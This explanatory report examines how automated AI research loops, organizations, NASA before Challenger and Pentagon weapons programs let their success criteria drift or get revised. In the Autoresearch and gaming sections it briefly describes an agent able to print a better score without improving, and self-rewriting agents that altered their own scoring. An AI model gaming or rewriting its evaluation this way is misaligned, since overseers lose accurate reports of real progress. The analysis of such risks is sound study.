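# Automated Research Loops That Can Revise Their Own Evaluation Criteria

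## How organizations learn, and how their standards move

In an automated research loop, an AI system repeatedly proposes a change, tests it, scores the result and decides what to keep. The change may be to a program, a language model or the AI system's own code. The loop's criterion is whatever defines success, which may be a metric, a test set, a judge, a grading guide or a pass mark. The evaluator is the program, model or person that applies the criterion and returns a score or verdict. While the criterion stays fixed, a rising score is at least some evidence that the work is improving. In some loops the criterion can also change, and then a rising score may come from a better system, an easier standard, or a mixture of the two that is hard to separate.

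Like automated research loops, firms and government agencies act, measure the outcome and adjust, and sometimes they adjust the measure itself. Researchers on organizational learning, the study of how organizations turn experience into routines, have studied this problem since the 1960s, and much of their vocabulary fits automated loops with little change.

### The parts of a research loop

Autoresearch, an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a convenient example because it contains very little besides the loop. An AI agent tries to improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. One file, which stays fixed, prepares the data and holds the scoring function. The agent freely edits a second file, about 630 lines that define the model and its training. A human writes the third file, which contains the agent's instructions.

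The codebase guide *Autoresearch* describes the cycle. The agent reads the instructions, thinks of a change to try (such as a deeper network), edits the training file and saves the new version. It then trains the model for five minutes and measures validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training. If the number falls, the agent logs "keep" in a results file; otherwise it restores the previous version and logs "discard". Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* shows one run of 83 experiments in which the agent kept 15 improvements.

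The loop has a proposer, an experiment, an evaluator, a selection step and a record. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026), a modeling specification for teams of people and AI agents, divides an improvement procedure into nearly the same steps: generate, acquire evidence, evaluate, select and retain. A criterion can change at any of these steps.

| Part | In autoresearch | How the criterion could change there |
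|---|---|---|
| Proposer | The agent, following written instructions | Someone rewrites the stated goal |
| Experiment | A five-minute training run | The time limit grows or shrinks |
| Evaluator | The scoring function and its held-back text | A different metric or easier text replaces the old |
| Selection | Keep if the score improved | "Improved" becomes "no worse than before" |
| Record | The results file and saved versions | Early scores vanish, and the baseline with them |

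The time limit is the least obvious entry. One change the agent kept in the 83-experiment run halved the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its weights. The note beside it reads "more steps", since smaller batches let the model fit more adjustments into the five-minute limit. With five hours, the agent might well have rejected the same edit. The time limit is therefore part of what "better" means in this loop, and anyone who changed it would change the criterion without touching the scoring function.

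### Gaming, drift and revision

A system can raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, even when nobody changes the criterion. This is called gaming, or reward hacking. It is possible in Autoresearch because the training file that the agent may edit also contains the lines that call the scoring function and print the result. An agent could therefore print a better number without changing the evaluator.

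Criteria drift is a change in the criterion that nobody decided on as such, or that nobody recorded and justified. NASA's acceptance of O-ring damage before the Challenger accident is the best-known human case. Criteria revision is an open change made for stated reasons by someone entitled to make it. Wang's specification includes a minimal bookkeeping rule for revisions. When the outcome criterion changes, its version changes too, and the team reports comparisons under the old and new versions separately.

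Rescoring an old result with today's evaluator helps tell these apart. If the score differs by more than ordinary noise, the criterion has changed, and it should be possible to tell from the record whether anyone decided to change it and why. If the score stays the same, the criterion probably hasn't changed for that kind of case, and the remaining question is whether the recent gains are real or gamed. Some behavior belongs in more than one category. For example, self-rewriting agents that altered their own scoring were gaming the evaluation by changing the criterion.

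### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Changing one's actions is usually called single-loop learning, and changing one's standards is called double-loop learning. The terms come from Chris Argyris, an organizational psychologist, and Donald Schön, a theorist of professional practice. They set out double-loop learning in a 1974 book, and Psych Safety's *Organizational Learning* recounts that they applied the distinction to whole organizations in another book in 1978. They define learning as detecting and correcting error. The learning is single-loop if an organization can correct the error while keeping its current policies and objectives. Double-loop learning involves "the modification of an organization's underlying norms, policies and objectives", in the 1978 wording quoted in the infed profile *Chris Argyris*.

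Argyris and Schön's standard illustration is a thermostat. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982, a reprint of a 1977 paper) describes one set to 68 degrees. It switches the heat on and off to hold the room at 68, which is single-loop learning because the program behind it is never questioned. Double-loop learning would be "the thermostat questioning its order". Argyris and Schön returned to the example in 1996, in *What Is an Organization That It May Learn?*, and credited the distinction to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. In Ashby's version, the setting changes and the system then holds the room to the new range. This version doesn't specify who changes the setting, which matters a great deal for an automated loop.

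Everything the autoresearch agent does under its instructions is single-loop, whereas replacing bits per byte with another measure would be double-loop. Builders of AI systems have used "double-loop" more loosely. *Evolving and Executing Research Plans via Double-Loop Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Argyris for a system in which one group of agents evolves research plans and another carries them out. A language model prompted with conference review forms acts as a review panel and rates the competing plans. Neither group changes how the panel rates, so both loops are single-loop by Argyris's definition.

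Argyris and Schön argue that the second loop is useful because some errors lie in the standard itself, and better performance under that standard makes them worse. Their example is a chemical firm that sets up a research division because it wants growth. The division invents consumer products with short life cycles and unfamiliar marketing, which the firm does not know how to sell. The managers also believe, perhaps without ever saying so, that the business should be predictable. Making the research division more efficient worsens the conflict. To resolve it, the managers have to notice that their norms of growth and predictability clash, then ask why they hold each one and what they would lose by relaxing it.

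That conflict can end without anyone learning from it. If the chief executive prevails by rank, or the factions reach a stalemate, the dispute stops but nobody understands it any better. If the managers work through the trade-off together and decide to lower their expectations for growth, Argyris and Schön are willing to call that double-loop learning, even though the standard went down. They distinguish it from deterioration, as when demand slackens and people become sloppy in their work, so a lower standard doesn't by itself prove drift. They also concede that the new norms may turn out to be undesirable, which means that a process that looks like reflection doesn't guarantee improvement. In their view, only a critique of the particular change and the inquiry behind it can settle whether the new norms are desirable.

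In Wang's simulations, a team chose among ways of organizing its work and could also replace the program it used to evaluate them, while the final outcome criterion stayed fixed. Replacing the program also brought in fresh evidence, so Wang gave a team with an unchanging program the same trials and labels. With the evidence matched, the effect of replacement depended on the team's memory. Replacement helped when the team kept all its evidence and the ranking of the options had reversed. The effect was small and uncertain with a memory of eight rounds, and replacement did harm when the team's evidence was reset. Much of the apparent benefit of a better evaluator can come from having looked at more cases.

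Argyris thought double-loop learning was rare. He wrote that most learning in organizations is single-loop, and that management information systems, quality control and audits exist to support that kind. His explanation was partly psychological. People under pressure try to stay in control, to win and to avoid embarrassment, and questioning an objective threatens whoever set it. He describes a newspaper whose top managers competed with one another destructively but insisted that the solution was a clearer structure and a tighter financial system. A year after they got both, some errors had gone, but the harder ones had become more difficult to discuss because the new system hid them. According to the infed profile, double-loop learning becomes almost impossible when the stakes are high, which is when an organization most needs it.

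According to the same profile, Argyris and his associates did the vast majority of the research on these models, so independent evidence is useful. In *Do projects learn across space and time?*, Ansar, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2026) examined cost overruns at the Olympic Games from 1960 to 2024. Overruns averaged 159 percent in real terms and showed no sustained improvement, although organizers learned many tactical lessons. Ansar and colleagues conclude that higher-level learning, their term for strategic shifts in norms and delivery models, did not occur. This supports Argyris's view that such learning is rare, but gives much less support to his explanation of why. They blame distance, the time between Games and the need for a new temporary committee to start over in each host city. A research loop with a complete log need not have any of these problems.

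### Targets that follow performance

Argyris and Schön wrote mostly about standards that people fail to change, while other research concerns standards that move almost by themselves. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that firms aim for satisfactory performance rather than the best possible. The aspiration level is the level of performance that separates success from failure. As the overview *Performance Feedback Theory* summarizes the argument, performance below this level prompts a search for alternatives, and performance above it strengthens the current strategy. Cyert and March based the aspiration level on three reference points, which Luo and Shinkle (2024) list as the firm's past aspiration, its past performance and the past performance of comparable organizations.

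Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, a review of the field, distinguish two ways in which targets change. Organizations may modify the indicator, as when accountants redefine a cost. Or they keep the indicator and shift the level they aspire to, which researchers most often model as some kind of moving average of past achievement. Leaving the comparison organizations aside, the simplest form is

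A(t) = αA(t−1) + (1−α)P(t−1)

where A is the aspiration level, P is performance, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the old aspiration. With α near 1 the target hardly moves. With α at 0 the target is simply last year's result.

Suppose performance falls by d points every year, and let G(t) be the shortfall, A(t) − P(t). Since P(t) = P(t−1) − d, substitution gives G(t) = αG(t−1) + d. The shortfall stops growing when G = αG + d, which gives G = d/(1−α). With α = 0.5 and a fall of 5 points a year, the shortfall settles at 5/(1−0.5) = 10 points.

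| Year | Performance | Aspiration | Shortfall against aspiration | Shortfall against the year-0 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 95 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 90 | 97.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 85 | 93.8 | 8.8 | 15 |
| 5 | 75 | 84.7 | 9.7 | 25 |
| 10 | 50 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 50 |

By year 10 performance has halved, but the managers see a miss of ten points, about what they saw in year 5, so a steady decline never looks worse to them than a constant miss. Likewise, an organization that gains five points every year sees a constant surplus of ten, which doesn't reveal that its performance has doubled. Only the last column, which needs a recorded baseline, shows the total change from the starting level.

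Faster adaptation makes matters worse. Levitt and March point out that a target that adapts very rapidly stays close to current performance, so landing above or below it is almost a matter of chance. For example, if α is 0 and the five-point decline is combined with random yearly swings, independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points, the declining organization beats its target in about 43 percent of years. Whatever its managers happened to be doing in those years looks like the cause. Levitt and March call this superstitious learning, in which the experience of learning is compelling but people have the connection between action and outcome wrong.

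Very high fixed targets have a similar defect. If every routine fails, failure doesn't show which one to drop. Adjusting the target somewhat is therefore sensible, as long as the original target isn't erased. Autoresearch uses a cruder rule that each new version must beat the current one, so the recorded standard can rise but never fall. A loop that set its pass mark at the average of its recent scores would follow the pattern in the table.

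Subtracting A(t−1) from both sides of the formula shows that it predicts a change in aspiration proportional to last period's gap between performance and aspiration, which researchers call the attainment discrepancy. Laboratory studies had supported that model by the early 1990s. Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002), in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, replicated the result with field data from a single company. This is decent evidence that working targets track performance. It does not establish that firms commonly let their targets fall for a decade without noticing, since they also watch competitors, and people inside them disagree.

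### Choosing the measure after the result

The formula leaves out motive, which Alexander Jordan and Pino Audia added in a 2012 theoretical article, "Self-Enhancement and Learning from Performance Feedback". When results are poor, they argued, decision-makers often protect their self-image instead of diagnosing the problem, by changing how they assess the result. They may decide afterwards that the goal they met was the important one, or restate a missed goal so abstractly that the outcome seems to satisfy it. They may also compare the result with something worse that could have happened. On this account, poor results prompt less change than Cyert and March's theory would predict.

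Having many goals makes it easier for an organization to report success. In *The Self-Enhancement Bias and Why We Should Expect Rigidity After Failure*, an interview-based article from the Tuck School of Business, Audia describes the paradox that companies that take on too many goals can become less accountable. If an organization has five independent measures and an even chance of doing well on each, it will do well on at least one 31 times out of 32. Someone who picks the measure after seeing the results can therefore nearly always report a success without falsifying a number.

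The experimental evidence concerns a related choice, whom to compare oneself with. *Self-Assessment, Self-Enhancement, and the Choice of Comparison Organizations for Evaluating Organizational Performance* (Audia, Brion and Greve, 2015) reports that participants in a self-enhancing frame of mind were more likely than those trying to assess themselves accurately to pick comparison organizations that performed worse and were less similar to their own. In a summary for managers, the business school IESE gives the hypothetical example of a car company's chief executive who compares the company with makers of household appliances or computer hardware. The performance of comparison organizations is the third of Cyert and March's reference points, so choosing weak ones lowers the aspiration level even though nobody has proposed lowering it. The experiment supports this mechanism, but because it induced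 the participants' frames of mind, it can't show how often executives make such choices with real money at stake.

Organizations have some natural protection here because they include people who have something to gain by disagreeing. Levitt and March observe that different groups hold different targets, that opponents of a policy feel no need to call it a success, and that new leaders tend to judge their predecessors' results more harshly. Evaluations in organizations are therefore more negative, or at least more mixed, than those of individuals.

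### Criteria that people discover by judging

The best argument against fixing the criterion on the first day and never changing it comes from a small study of people who evaluate language models. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks. A language model suggests criteria, and the user marks sample outputs with a thumbs up or down. The tool then writes several candidate checks for each criterion and keeps the one that best matches the user's marks. The task was to extract named entities, such as companies and people, from 100 tweets.

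The participants needed criteria in order to grade, but they could not state those criteria until they had graded some outputs. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they had not foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. One noticed that the model sometimes returned "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and had to decide whether a name taken from a hashtag should count. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Another twice gave bad marks to outputs that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier marks. When a criterion is frozen, the grades remain comparable but no longer reflect what the grader thinks.

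Shankar and colleagues call all of this criteria drift, a wider use of the term than the one adopted here. A developer who sees a new kind of failure, adds a criterion for it and writes down why has made a revision, not drifted. Their most instructive case is harder to classify. Two participants began with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun. After seeing that the model's outputs often broke the rule, both wanted to require only that most of them be proper nouns. They may have written "all" carelessly at first, or they may have got used to what the model could do and lowered their standard to match. The written change would be the same in either case, and the participants themselves may not have known which explanation was right.

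Shankar and colleagues argue that people's criteria depend on the particular outputs they have seen, so any change to the system, such as a new underlying model, can shift them. This is a concern for research loops, which repeatedly change their systems on purpose. Several participants in the study revised their earlier grades once their views had settled. A loop could do the same by rescoring old results under the new criterion, but it would have to run the evaluator more often.

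This early finding comes from nine expert programmers using one tool on one modest task. When asked whether the finished checks agreed with their own grades, they gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. Later work has mostly built on the idea that criteria need refining. *EvalAssist* (2025) presents a tool in which users define, test and refine the criteria that a language-model judge applies. Its user studies found that people preferred direct scoring for structured tasks and side-by-side comparison for subjective ones. That result concerns how to judge and bears only indirectly on whether criteria change. *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes standard documentation for such judges, in which users record the concept they want to measure and the criteria that stand for it, and explain how they validated any new ones. It also warns against designing a study around what the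 evaluation tool can do. Such documentation would turn much silent drift into open revision. In the proper-noun case, the two participants would at least have to write down a reason, such as "the model rarely manages all of them", which a second reader could challenge.

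## NASA's acceptance of O-ring damage before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters. Engineers had been finding damaged seals in these joints since the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, and each time NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, decided the shuttle could keep flying. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, their reaction was "to increase the amount of damage considered 'acceptable.'" The changes in this criterion can be traced because the seals had a clear original standard, measurements in thousandths of an inch, and a formal review before every launch.

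### The original standard

Thiokol shipped each booster in segments, and crews at the launch site connected them at joints called field joints. Another joint attached the nozzle. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary ring to seal it and a secondary ring as a backup. The rings in the field joints were about 0.28 inch thick, and a layer of putty was meant to keep hot gas away from them. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected the gas to touch the rings, so their standard allowed no erosion.

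NASA first relaxed its requirement for a working backup seal. In a 1977 test the joint bent open under pressure instead of closing, which could lift the secondary ring off the metal it had to seal against. Leon Ray and John Miller, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected repeatedly, but NASA kept the design. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the backup might fail and stopped rating the joint as redundant. Shuttle rules required such systems to survive a failure, so NASA headquarters waived the rule for this joint in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

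This formal revision of the criteria changed little in practice. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol continued to believe that the backup would work in all but exceptional cases, and some documents still carried the old rating after the accident.

### Flight by flight

The table lists the flights that most changed how much O-ring damage NASA would accept. "Soot" means that hot gas had blown past the primary O-ring before it sealed.

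| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inch of erosion on a primary ring in a field joint | Headquarters review for the next flight did not mention it |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion of up to 0.050 inch in a field joint, and erosion in a nozzle joint | Reviewers accepted the possibility of "some O-ring erosion" |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Erosion and soot in two field joints; first heat damage to a secondary ring | Thiokol called it consistent with earlier erosion |
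| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171 inch of erosion on a primary ring in a nozzle joint, and 0.032 inch on its backup | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it six times |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Erosion in a nozzle joint; soot in two field joints | Marshall reported it as "within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | Erosion in both nozzle joints, and soot in one | Marshall reported no flight anomalies |

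The decisive change in the standard for O-rings came after mission 41-B. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inch, and in a laboratory test a ring still sealed with 0.095 inch missing. Reviewers cleared the next flight on that margin of about 5 percent. This replaced the original standard, under which gas was not supposed to reach the rings, with one that accepted damage if the ring would still seal. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of Marshall, generally defends the center's managers against the Commission, but it too describes Marshall as "diluting its original standard of no erosion".

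One of the safety checks made O-ring damage more common. After assembling a joint, crews pumped gas between its two rings to see whether they held. Putty could hide a bad ring at low pressure, so engineers raised the test pressure. The higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could shoot through these holes at the rings during launch. The Rogers Commission found that the share of flights with erosion or soot in the nozzle joints rose from 12 percent at a test pressure of 50 pounds per square inch to 56 percent at 100 and 88 percent at 200. NASA and Thiokol knew that the test could cause the holes, but they kept the higher pressure because they wanted proof that the rings were in place.

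Flight 51-B should have discredited the erosion limit. The primary O-ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, explained that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed first. Engineers blamed the failure on a leak check done at too low a pressure and treated a higher-pressure check as the solution. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why the failed analysis of the nozzle joint had not cast doubt on the similar analysis of the field joint. Mulloy replied that the field joints were already getting the higher-pressure check.

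In July 1985 Marshall made the O-ring problem a formal launch constraint. Under its 1980 guidance, a constraint stood until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it "will not occur" on the coming flight. Mulloy took this to mean checking whether the latest damage was "within our experience base", and on that basis he waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The procedure was still followed, but the test was now whether the damage looked familiar. Mulloy agreed when a commissioner suggested to him that the criteria for flight had gone up as experience of erosion grew.

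Familiar damage then began to disappear from the records. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, testified that Marshall did not classify erosion as an anomaly, so cases never entered the system that would have reported them to his office. In December 1985, Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem in Marshall's tracking system while its engineers were still looking for a fix. Asked why, the Thiokol manager Brian Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's records listed the problem as closed on January 23, five days before the launch. Mulloy later called that entry an error.

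The deepest erosion found on a field joint's primary O-ring before the accident was 0.053 inch, on STS-2, the second shuttle flight. Erosion in the field joints did not worsen with each flight, but reviewers came to accept a wider range of damage, and with more confidence. The record could look reassuring because, according to NASA's charts for the Commission's hearings, only 6 of 171 field joints had any erosion of the primary ring, and every field joint examined had sealed.

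Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. Successful flights are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been (24/25)^24, or about 38 percent.

### Normalized or overruled

The best-known explanation of these decisions is in sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance, which Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes as deviations from norms becoming ingrained in an organization. With the O-rings, engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched. The next review then started from the risk they had just accepted. Vaughan argued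 that this process led engineers and managers together to a view of the situation that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

Vaughan at first took some of the managers' actions for violations, but told Times Higher Education that they turned out to be "actions completely consistent with NASA rules". For example, NASA had a procedure for waiving safety constraints, and Mulloy had the authority to issue the six waivers that look like misconduct to an outsider. However, NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle program office in Houston, and Marshall did not report the one that Mulloy waived.

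The rival interpretation, that engineers recognized the danger and managers overrode them, also has good evidence. Much of it comes from *Pre-Disaster Background*, seal expert Roger Boisjoly's account of Thiokol in the year before the accident. Boisjoly thought cold weather had caused the soot on 51-C, but NASA managers insisted on softer wording for the higher review boards. In March 1985 Thiokol tested how quickly a squeezed ring sprang back. At 100°F it kept contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Thiokol's engineering managers considered the result too sensitive to release, and NASA first saw it in July. That month Boisjoly warned a Thiokol vice president in writing that a similar failure in a field joint could kill the crew.

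The contract did not encourage caution. *The Challenger Accident* reports that the contract offered fees of up to 14 percent of its value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1 percent for safety. NASA was also trying to increase its launch rate to 24 flights a year.

### The night before launch

In a teleconference on the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers recommended delaying the launch until the O-rings would be at least 53°F. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. According to testimony before the Rogers Commission, George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it.

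Thiokol's representatives then left the line to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive present, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After about half an hour, Thiokol recommended launching. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room had spoken in favor of it. Aldrich and the other senior officials responsible for the launch never heard about the objection.

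Some of this plainly supports the second reading. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". The evidence about the schedule is less clear. Mulloy acknowledged saying something like "we may not be able to launch until next April" but said it was taken out of context, and Mason testified that the remark made little difference.

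But the engineers' own threshold of 53°F fits Vaughan's account. It was the O-ring temperature on 51-C, the coldest flight so far and, in Boisjoly's view, the one with the worst soot. No test had established it as a safe limit. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying under normal circumstances, "normal being within the data base we had". The objectors, like their managers, were using past flights as the standard. By that standard Challenger should not have launched, because the joint temperature was 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight.

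Marshall's managers avoided this conclusion by reversing the burden of proof. Reviewers normally expected a contractor to show that its hardware was ready. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. Boisjoly had no data to quantify the danger, and someone on the call pointed out that flight 61-A had shown soot at 75°F.

The managers compared temperatures only among flights with damage and saw no pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have helped. The Commission did so and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. All four came after the field joints began getting the strongest leak check, which might account for some of the damage. But among the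 15 flights after that change, six of which had damage, the chance is still only about 1 in 90. These figures are rough because the temperature cutoff was chosen after seeing the results, but they are much better evidence than the argument about 61-A.

Normalization of O-ring damage explains why the shuttle was still flying in January 1986 and why the engineers had no firmer limit to defend, but not why Thiokol changed its answer in half an hour. Pressure from Marshall and the executives' power to overrule the engineers explain that better.

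### Columbia and independent technical authority

After the accident, NASA redesigned the joint, adding a metal lip to stop it from opening, a third O-ring and heaters. It also created a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the NASA administrator. Flights resumed in 1988. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. On February 1, hot gas entered through the damage during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

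The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found a similar history with foam debris. NASA's design requirements had ruled out debris that could endanger the shuttle, yet foam had been striking it since the first flight, and managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. In October 2002, foam hit a booster on another flight. It came from the same area of the tank as the foam that later struck Columbia. Managers did not classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly, and they flew again before the analysis was complete. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers again had to prove there was a danger, this time when they asked for images of its wing.

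In *System Effects*, a later essay on the two accidents, Vaughan points out that the shuttle was still experimental, although NASA treated it as operational. Every mission produced anomalies on many parts, so neither erosion nor foam stood out as the warning it later appeared to be. Vaughan had also worked with the board, so its agreement with the 1996 book is not independent confirmation. The headquarters safety office had not ended the pattern, partly because safety staff at NASA's centers still got their funding from the programs they were checking.

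The board proposed an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, hold the sole power to grant waivers, and verify readiness for launch. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. In 1985, by contrast, Mulloy was responsible for having the boosters ready to fly, and he also imposed the launch constraint and waived it.

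NASA gave the role to its chief engineer. The clearest test came in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the next launch over concerns about foam. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could take shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials accepted the decision, and the flight returned safely. Unlike in 1986, the objection reached the administrator in writing, but the officials could not veto the launch.

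The accident record doesn't show whether the reform made flights safer. NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia without losing a crew. Up to and including Columbia, it had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate 22 safe flights in a row would happen about two-thirds of the time even if nothing had improved. NASA had also changed the tank and begun inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so the reform would not be the only possible cause of any improvement.

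### Small steps from the last accepted state

Suppose reviewers accept any result that is at most a small amount δ worse than the worst result they have already accepted. After n such decisions, the standard can be up to nδ below where it began, although nobody approved a change larger than δ. Moving aspiration levels can hide a decline in a similar way, but there the target follows performance almost automatically, whereas at NASA each change came with tests, calculations and a signature.

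Even a large increase in damage can be accepted as a small step. The O-ring erosion on 51-B, at 0.171 inch, was more than three times the erosion on STS-2. Engineers treated it as a small step because they found a separate cause for it, believed they had fixed that cause, and went back to comparing new damage with old. If they had compared each flight with the original requirement, they would have found in 1986, as in 1981, that hot gas was reaching rings it should never have touched.

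## Cost baselines in US weapons programs

NASA's reviewers compared new damage with the damage they had last accepted. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) similarly replaced weapons programs' cost estimates and then measured cost growth from the new ones. Congress eventually partly fixed this by keeping the first estimate in use alongside the latest.

### The law and its moving baseline

In the early 1980s the Black Hawk helicopter, the Patriot missile and other prominent weapons ran far over budget. Senator Sam Nunn won a one-year rule in 1981 that required overruns to be reported, and he and Representative Dave McCurdy persuaded Congress to make it permanent in 1982. Senator John Tower, an early skeptic, compared reporting an overrun afterwards to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks," as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy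 Act*, a background report last updated in 2016.

The Nunn-McCurdy Act sets thresholds for growth in a weapons program's unit cost, which is its cost divided by the number of units. One measure of unit cost includes development and construction, and the other covers only procurement. If either rises 15 percent above the baseline, the Pentagon has to notify Congress. At 25 percent, the secretary of defense also has to certify in writing that the program is essential to national security and that its new cost estimate is reasonable, among other things. Crossing either threshold is called a breach.

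At first the baseline was usually the previous year's cost report, as in the aspiration formula with α at 0. A program's unit cost could rise 14 percent every year, nearly doubling in five years, without a breach. In 1994 Congress tied the baseline to the estimate in the program's approved plan and took inflation out of the calculation. The new baseline could last for years, but officials could still replace it.

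### How growth disappeared from the reports

The Pentagon calls replacing a program's baseline "rebaselining". Officials rebaselined a program when its requirements changed, it entered a new phase, they restructured it, or its cost or schedule slipped too far. For *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed more than 650 Pentagon reports on major programs from 1996 to 2003. GAO accepted that a new baseline helps managers when the old goals are out of reach, but it noted that rebaselining also "resets the measurement of cost growth to zero". No law required the Pentagon to tell Congress when it rebaselined a program.

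Of the 81 programs in the 2003 reports, 49 had received a new baseline more than once. The F/A-22 fighter program received 14 new baselines after it started in 1992. The table gives procurement cost per unit, adjusted for inflation.

| Program | Reported: change since latest baseline | Not reported: change since first baseline |
|---|---|---|
| F/A-22 fighter | −0.3% in 4 months | +72% in 143 months |
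| H-1 helicopter upgrades | −1% in 20 months | +102% in 87 months |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | −4% in 87 months | +126% in 254 months |
| V-22 tiltrotor aircraft | +6% in 20 months | +132% in 212 months |
| Javelin anti-tank missile | +4% in 34 months | +208% in 174 months |

The numbers in the middle column are all accurate. The Pentagon also gave Congress a cost history going back to the first estimate, but did not adjust it for inflation, which could also hide cost growth. In that history, the cost of the F/A-18E/F fighter appeared to rise from $94.6 million per aircraft to $94.9 million. In constant 2005 dollars, it rose from $70.2 million to $96.0 million, or 37 percent. The first estimate probably allowed for more inflation than the later one, and the difference offset most of the real growth.

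A senior official had to approve each new baseline, so the Pentagon revised the criterion openly within its own ranks. Congress could learn of a change much later. The DD(X) destroyer got a new baseline on April 23, 2002, but Congress received no report of it until April 2003, after passing a defense budget in between. A reader of the annual reports could easily have mistaken a recent reset for good cost control.

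Officials also set aside cost growth they attributed to buying fewer units. The unit cost of the Army's Comanche helicopter rose 62 percent, from $31.3 million to $50.6 million, while the planned purchase fell from 1,213 to 650. The Pentagon attributed 44 percentage points of that increase to the smaller order and reported a breach of 18 percent, which avoided the certification required at 25 percent. It told GAO in writing that in such cases it revised the baseline to "zero out" the increase. GAO calculated that without these adjustments, 25 programs instead of 17 would have reported breaches in fiscal years 2001 to 2003, and 19 instead of 10 would have needed certification.

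The Pentagon had a reasonable argument for the adjustments. When it cut its order for the Small Diameter Bomb from 24,000 to 12,600, the price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. Yet unit cost as the law defines it rose 17 percent, because the development costs were spread over fewer bombs. But officials often cut orders because a weapon has become too expensive, so excluding the effect of every cut would hide the overruns that caused many of them.

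The Pentagon called some of GAO's findings "overly harsh" because, it said, it had supplied everything the law required. That was largely true, which meant the law required the wrong comparison. The Pentagon still agreed to GAO's recommendations, including one to report unit cost against the first full estimate, in constant dollars.

### Keeping the original baseline

Congress wrote that comparison into law in January 2006. The current thresholds are in the U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions; applicability of reporting requirements; constant base year dollars*. A breach is "significant" if unit cost is at least 15 percent over the current baseline or 30 percent over the original one. It is "critical" if unit cost is at least 25 percent over the current baseline or 50 percent over the original.

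Suppose a unit cost starts at 100, and officials reset the current baseline after each rise of 14 percent.

| Rise | Unit cost | Over current baseline | Over original baseline | Breach under the 2006 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 114.00 | 14% | 14.00% | None |
| Second | 129.96 | 14% | 29.96% | None |
| Third | 148.15 | 14% | 48.15% | Significant |
| Fourth | 168.90 | 14% | 68.90% | Critical |

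Under the old rule, this program would never have had a breach, however long it continued. Measuring from the original baseline catches the growth because the increases accumulate. After n increases of a fraction g each, unit cost has grown by a fraction (1+g)^n − 1. Smaller increases only postpone the breach. With 5 percent increases, total growth passes 30 percent at the sixth and 50 percent at the ninth.

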